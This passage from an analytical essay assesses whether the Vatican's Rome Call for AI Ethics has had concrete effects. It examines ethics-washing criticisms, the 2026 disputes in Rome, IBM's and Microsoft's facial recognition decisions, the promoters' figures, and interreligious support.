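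The claim about regulation is the most damaging of these criticisms and has the least evidence. To prove it, someone would have to find Microsoft, IBM or Cisco citing the Call as a reason for lighter rules while lobbying on the EU AI Act. The Next Web and Richards could not have done so, because they wrote in March 2020, a year before the Commission proposed the Act. Evidence of lobbying alone would not be enough, because large companies lobby on most laws that affect them.

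### Two disputes in May 2026

The same suspicions surfaced in Rome around the publication of *Magnifica Humanitas*, in two arguments that were not about the Call.

On 18 May, a week before the encyclical came out, Bishop Antonio Staglianò told reporters that if the Church organised a code of ethics, profit-driven technology giants "would manipulate it, bypass it and exploit it as they please". Staglianò is president of the Pontifical Academy of Theology, a different body from the one that launched the Call. According to Catholic News Service's *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough* (2026), he added that the world has many beautiful charters of human rights and asked who had abided by them. He was speaking of a hypothetical code, but his remark also fits the Call, whose drafters started from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

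His remedy would not satisfy The Next Web. He wants to change the human heart, and he called ethical guidelines on their own a "cold code of regulations" that is hard to enforce. His academy has not given up on companies, though. When he presented its new observatory on digital technology and the environment, his colleague Carlo Simeone said it hoped to build a bridge to firms that show "a certain sensitivity", which is close to what the Call's promoters have been trying to do since 2020.

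The other argument concerned Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who sat on the panel with Leo XIV when the Pope presented the encyclical on 25 May. Zambrano (2026), in *Il Papa e il miliardario ateo*, asked where dialogue ends and marketing begins. He compared the scene to Leo XIII presenting his encyclical on labour beside the arms manufacturer Krupp, and pointed to Anthropic's agreement with the US Defense Department, worth up to $200 million. He would have accepted a company executive at a conference or seminar, but not at the presentation of an encyclical. Paolo Carozza, a law professor at Notre Dame who chairs the Meta Oversight Board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he had "no doubt the frontier AI companies would love to co-opt religious communities". The newspaper also noted that the encyclical attacks the power of technology companies at length, so Olah's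 presence evidently did not lead to a gentle text.

Olah got a more prominent place beside a pope than Smith, Kelly or Robbins ever had, and he did not have to sign a pledge to get it. This suggests that the prestige comes more from access to the Vatican than from the Call, though signatories do at least leave a written pledge.

### The case for engagement

Ciucci came closest to an answer in this second dispute. "Those who create the technology also have to bear responsibility," he told The Philadelphia Inquirer. "So we need to talk to them." He was defending the contact with Anthropic, but the argument applies equally to Microsoft.

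Ciucci does not answer the ethics-washing charge directly in his other recent remarks on AI. In *Scienza, tecnologia ed etica*, a talk to a church conference on disability, Ciucci (2025) summed up AI as "wow, wow, wow". He argued, as he would again in 2026, that the destination matters more than the guardrails. He also warned that the technology might serve only a few of the ultra-rich, and that nobody should build it on other people's backs. Both warnings could be used to criticise a technology company, but he named none. In SIR's *Note of the Holy See on Artificial Intelligence*, an interview about a Vatican document on AI, he listed lack of accountability among the risks, again without discussing the Call's signatories.

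Archbishop Pegoraro made a more practical case when Salesforce signed in October 2025. In a statement published by the Holy See Press Office, he said that companies with such resources and technical skill are ideally placed to develop concrete solutions that put the principles into effect. He must be right up to a point, since only Microsoft can change Microsoft's software. But this is an argument for talking to companies, which doesn't require a signing ceremony. The critics object to what a company can show people after it signs.

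A better defence would be that people can hold a public signature against the company that gave it. An employee who objected to a surveillance contract, for instance, could ask the company's president why he had signed. Ciucci and Pegoraro do not make this argument in these remarks, and Benanti weakens it. He told Cisco's newsroom that the Call "is not about evaluation or compliance" and is a voluntary offer of value. Employees, journalists or shareholders would therefore have to hold the companies to account, and the text gives them few specific promises to quote.

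The engagement argument also leaves open who else should take part. Marco Fioretti, an Italian technology writer, raised this with the Academy in March 2020, in Zona-M's *Vatican calls for ethics*. He was glad the Academy had acted and agreed that big technology companies should be involved. But he asked why only huge corporations and other large organisations had been at the launch, when the Call refers to representing all the needs affected by AI, particularly those of the weak. Universities, faith groups and small associations have since signed, which partly addresses his concern, though people harmed by AI systems are still hard to find among the signatories.

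Some Catholic observers think the Vatican's work on AI had become too narrow. Giovanni Tridente, writing in SettimanaNews' *Dossier Intelligenza artificiale* (2026), credits the Academy with bringing the Church into the debate early, and says that through the Call it more or less monopolised the Vatican's public voice on AI, "in the best sense". But he thinks the subject is too closely identified with one circle, one vocabulary and one network of advisers. He welcomes the commission on AI that Leo XIV set up on 12 May 2026, which treats AI as a matter of work, peace and inequality as well as a subject for dialogue with big technology companies. The Academy is one of seven Vatican bodies on the commission, so a company that wants to discuss AI with the Vatican may no longer need to go through the Call's promoters.

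## Has the Rome Call had any concrete effect?

A company that signs the Call and later does something admirable has not necessarily done it because of the Call. A fair test would ask four questions about any change in its conduct:

- Did the company make the change after signing?
- Did it depart from what the company was already doing or had already promised?
- Did it cost the company anything, such as sales or a delayed product?
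- Has someone in a position to know given the Call credit for it?

The condition about cost is the most debatable, since a cheap change can still be a real effect. But companies often make cheap improvements, while a company that gives up money can usually explain why. The test will also miss influence that isn't public. An engineer at IBM, for example, may have read the Call and talked her manager out of a project without anyone outside the company knowing. A change that fails the test may still be partly due to the Call, though critics have no reason to assume so without evidence.

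| Change | After signing? | New? | Costly? | Credited to the Call? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM drops general-purpose facial recognition, June 2020 | Yes | Yes | Probably very little | No; IBM gave other reasons |
| Microsoft suspends facial recognition sales to US police, June 2020 | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Not in its anniversary or Hiroshima statements |
| IBM co-founds the AI Alliance, December 2023 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No; IBM calls it "in line with" the Call |
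| Cisco, after signing in April 2024 | No specific change announced at Hiroshima | – | – | – |

### Facial recognition in June 2020

IBM's withdrawal from facial recognition is the best candidate for a concrete effect, because facial recognition is the only high-risk technology the Call's drafters named. On 8 June 2020, just over three months after the signing, IBM's new chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software. Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, called it the boldest move yet by a big technology company against discriminatory use of the technology.

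Krishna's reasons concerned race and policing in the United States. The commentary *IBM takes a stand on race and bias* reproduces his letter, which opens with IBM's history on equal opportunity and the deaths of George Floyd, Ahmaud Arbery and Breonna Taylor. Krishna presents the decision alongside proposals for police reform. He cites IBM's own principles, which predate the Call, as his ethical standard and does not mention the Call.

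The decision also seems to have begun earlier. A Washington Post report republished by The Nation Thailand, *IBM's decision to abandon facial recognition technology fueled by years of debate* (2020), cited a person familiar with the decision who described it as the culmination of more than two years of criticism from human rights and privacy advocates. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese firm Face++ misidentified women and people of colour more often than white men. Another source told Reuters, in a story published by The Express Tribune, that IBM made its product decisions over a period of months. The Call could therefore have played some part, but this timing is not evidence that it did.

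IBM did not give up much by dropping facial recognition. A Morningstar analyst said it was a very small part of the company's business and expected little financial impact, and CNBC reported that it brought in no significant revenue.

Two days after Krishna's letter, Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition software for a year, and Microsoft announced its own suspension the next day. The promoters do not list Amazon among the large companies that have signed the Call. Since Amazon acted in the same week as two companies that had signed, the protests over Floyd's death are a much better explanation than the Call.

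Microsoft's decision fits the Call's wording more closely than IBM's does. The company said it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until a national law governed its use, and the Call's drafters had asked for new forms of regulation. Three years later, Microsoft still barred state and local police in the US from using its Azure face service, according to its website. But the policy was only partly a departure for Microsoft, which was already cautious about such sales before the signing. Smith said in April 2019 that the company had declined one to a California law enforcement agency.

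In February 2021 FAO (2021) published a statement for the Call's first anniversary, with remarks from the main signatories. Dario Gil described IBM's governance framework, risk assessments, staff training and open-source tools, and Microsoft's Brad Smith said the Call helped to promote a respectful and inclusive "conversation" about AI and society. Neither mentioned facial recognition, although both companies had restricted its sale eight months before. If they had thought the Call contributed to those restrictions, the anniversary would have been a natural occasion to say so.

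### Later claims by IBM, Cisco and Salesforce

In its press release for the Hiroshima signing, IBM (2024) called the aims of the AI Alliance "in line with" the Call's principles. This is a claim of compatibility, which a company could make about almost any respectable project. IBM had co-founded the Alliance, a group of more than 100 companies, universities and other bodies, including Meta, in December 2023 to promote open-source AI. IBM presents the Alliance as a continuation of its own long-standing commitment to open development.

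Cisco had said when it signed that its own principles already matched the Call's, so it had little to change. Three months later in Hiroshima, Dave West, its president for Asia Pacific, Japan and Greater China, said that Cisco remained committed to its ambition of using AI to help power an inclusive future, according to the Holy See Press Office. Salesforce announced nothing new either when it signed in October 2025. Its president, Sabastian Niles, spoke of "deepening" an existing commitment and named Agentforce, a product the company was already selling. At the same ceremony, the Academy's new president, Monsignor Renzo Pegoraro, said that abstract principles were not enough and that ethics had to be translated into practice, which these companies had yet to show they had done.

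Some legal scholars have made larger claims for the Call. Santoro (2025), in *Chiesa cattolica e intelligenza artificiale*, a study of the Church's interventions on AI, says that IBM's and Google's principles are "in direct connection" with the text. IBM's predate the Call, and Google is not among the large signatories that the promoters name, so the connection can hardly be more than a resemblance. Santoro also cites Antonio Fuccillo's view that companies are the main parties to the Call because their self-regulation is more effective than legislation would be, and quotes Marco Ventura, who describes the Call as a *sui generis* concordat with the digital multinationals. A concordat is a treaty in which the Holy See and a state both take on obligations, and it is hard to say what obligations Microsoft or IBM took on under the Call.

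### IBM's contract with the UK Home Office

IBM's conduct since 2020 has also drawn criticism. Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* reports that the company signed a £54.7 million contract with the British government in 2023 for a biometrics platform. The platform was to match fingerprints first, then faces for immigration, and finally faces for the police. Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and 'general purpose' fear* adds that the platform's uses include issuing passports and visas.

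The system compares a person's photograph with many others in a database, which is called "one-to-many" matching. In September 2020, IBM had described this as the type of facial recognition most likely to be used for mass surveillance and racial profiling. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International said that no use of it was compatible with human rights law. IBM's spokesman, Imtiaz Mufti, denied any conflict with the company's promises, saying that the platform was not used for mass surveillance and could not process video, which systems that scan crowds typically need. Searching a database for a suspect does differ from scanning a crowd, but IBM had warned in 2020 about one-to-many matching itself.

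Wilding judges the contract against Krishna's letter and does not mention the Rome Call. The Call would be harder to use to support the charge, because it rules out neither facial recognition nor its use by police. Krishna's letter named something IBM would no longer sell, and three years later journalists and campaigners could quote it back to the company. The Call would have been far more useful to them if it had contained one sentence that specific.

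### What the promoters count

The promoters' figures mostly measure the Call's reach. Ciucci counts dozens of digital companies and more than 200 universities as signatories. The RenAIssance Foundation's report for October 2022 to October 2023 gives the attendance and signatures at the Notre Dame summit, and adds that a group of Latin American university deans signed in September 2023 after meeting the Pope. The attendance is slightly uncertain, since the Foundation counts 28 universities at Notre Dame and the Tech Ethics Lab counts 36.

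In the same report, the Foundation describes a signature as "a lever for the adoption of algorethics by design". By that description, signatures are a means to adoption, but the report names no company that changed a product or a policy. Neither the report nor Ciucci's 2026 article cites an independent study of how signatories behave.

The closest the report comes to work on actual practice is the first paper from the Foundation's study centre, which Simona Bonini Baldini wrote in April 2023 about the use of AI in managing migration. It was still awaiting publication when the report appeared. The centre was planning a second paper, with interviews at Germany's federal migration office, the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch and the Immigration Policy Lab. The subject is sensible, since a bad algorithm could do a lot of damage to an asylum claim. The paper is evidence that the Foundation does research,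 but it would affect practice only if a migration office did something differently because of it.

Universities may be a better place than companies to look for results. At the Notre Dame summit, participants suggested a shared catalogue of courses, joint pressure on accrediting bodies to make AI ethics compulsory, and more incentives for academics to study it. The Tech Ethics Lab reported these ideas two weeks later, too early for anyone to have carried them out. But university curricula are public, and deans have little reason to hide where a new course came from. One compulsory course that a university credited to the Call would be better evidence of its effect than the list of signatories.

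The most ambitious figure came from Hiroshima. The Holy See Press Office noted that 85 percent of the world's people identify with a religious tradition and that leaders from all the major religions had signed, and concluded that the Call's platform was "representative of most people on the planet". This does not follow, because a Hindu leader's signature does not commit a billion Hindus to the text, and most of them have probably never heard of it.

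### The UN, the G7 and Vatican City

The promoters can point to more developments in institutions, but it is easy to mistake what followed the Call for what it caused.

At Hiroshima, Paolo Benanti presented an addendum on generative AI, which produces text and images. The Call dates from before the public release of ChatGPT, and its drafters had written mainly about algorithms that make decisions. Some months before Hiroshima, a promoter, apparently Benanti, told Fortune Italia that the principles now had to be applied to large language models, and that protecting individual users had become urgent because these systems interact with them directly. According to the Holy See Press Office, the addendum treats the governance of generative AI as a continuing process that needs a sustained commitment from everyone involved. The Call did lead to this document, but the promoters were adding to their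 own text, and the press office does not report that Microsoft, IBM or Cisco signed the addendum or agreed to do anything under it.

Benanti had also joined the United Nations' 39-member advisory body on AI, which Secretary-General António Guterres announced on 26 October 2023. The RenAIssance Foundation lists the appointment among its main events of the year. His work on the Call may well have helped him get the seat, but he is also a professor who specialises in the ethics of technology, which would be reason enough to choose him. The seat does not establish influence on the UN, since it does not show that the body recommended anything it would otherwise have left out.

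In his keynote at Hiroshima, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that the Call embodied "the spirit needed for global AI governance" and was aligned with the Secretary-General's efforts. His praise is good evidence of the Call's standing at the UN. But like IBM's remark about the AI Alliance, it doesn't show that either effort shaped the other.

Ciucci makes a stronger claim about the Vatican itself, writing that the Call's launch prompted a good deal of activity by Pope Francis and several Vatican institutions, including about ten papal speeches and texts on AI. He lists among these Francis's address on 14 June 2024 to the G7, the group of large advanced economies. As the Academy's chancellor, Ciucci is well placed to know, and the Call quite plausibly made AI a more regular subject for the Pope. It did not start his interest, however. Santoro cites a September 2019 speech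 in which Francis told a Vatican seminar on the digital age that technological progress needed an ethics of the common good. Ciucci does not discuss whether the G7 address changed what any member government did.

The Vatican's own law is the most concrete case. On 16 December 2024 the Pontifical Commission for Vatican City State issued guidelines on AI, which took effect on 1 January 2025. Unlike the Call, they place prohibitions on particular people and bodies, namely the city state's administration, courts, staff and suppliers. They ban, among other things, subliminal manipulation that could harm people, systems that shut out people with disabilities, and uses that create social inequality.

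In his subtitle, Santoro traces a path from the Call to these guidelines, but in the text he says that they implement the "many interventions" of the Holy See and are directly connected with those of Francis, without singling out the Call as their source. The guidelines share the Call's concern with transparency, privacy and discrimination, but so do most documents on AI ethics. Their ban on subliminal manipulation resembles one in the EU AI Act, which the EU had approved seven months earlier, and their ban on uses that conflict with the Pope's mission has no parallel in the Call. The Call was probably part of the background to the guidelines. Even on the most favourable reading, it would have influenced the rules of a very small state whose ruler had already endorsed it.

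### Support among the religions

Ciucci reports that every religious leader the Academy invited to sign did so at once. He was involved in the events and would know of any refusals. But the Academy chose whom to invite, and people who accept an invitation to a signing ceremony generally intend to sign. Ciucci's survey includes the work of Lisa Schirch, an Anabaptist scholar he counts among the more critical religious voices on AI, but he does not list her as a signatory.

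He is candid about how far the cooperation depended on Rome, writing that it may be surprising, "or even worrying", that the only interreligious events on AI were those the Holy See promoted. This is a little too hard on the others, since his own survey includes a podcast with nine experts from different faiths, produced by the Templeton foundation, and a 2025 dialogue in Britain between representatives of three monotheistic religions. Elsewhere he says, more accurately, that the dialogue continued essentially in the wake of the events in Rome and Hiroshima.

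The AI Faith & Civil Society Commission is the best example of what grew out of those events. It held meetings in London and Abu Dhabi in 2023 and 2024, which the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace supported and several other signatories attended. The participants may have met through the Call, and they went on to work together without the Academy in charge. Ciucci doesn't say that the Commission would not have existed without the Call, but it seems a likelier effect of the Call than anything IBM or Microsoft has done.

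Religious groups have also discussed AI separately. Santoro describes a congress in Cairo in September 2023 at which more than 200 Muslim representatives discussed digital communication and recommended using AI as a tool and never as a replacement for human intelligence. Two months later, the Italian Buddhist Union held a symposium on consciousness and AI. Santoro does not trace either meeting to the Call, and both groups could recognize the importance of AI without the Vatican.

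Muzaffar Iqbal reviewed the January 2023 signing in the journal *Theology and Science*. According to Ciucci's summary, Iqbal credits the Holy See with prompting Islam to think about AI. He does not object to Jews, Christians and Muslims working together on it, but he considers the reference to the Virgin Mary at the end of Francis's speech out of place at an interreligious event. Ciucci promotes the Rome Call and may have chosen the friendlier parts of the review. If his summary is fair, the review is some outside evidence that the initiative made people think about a subject they might otherwise have neglected.
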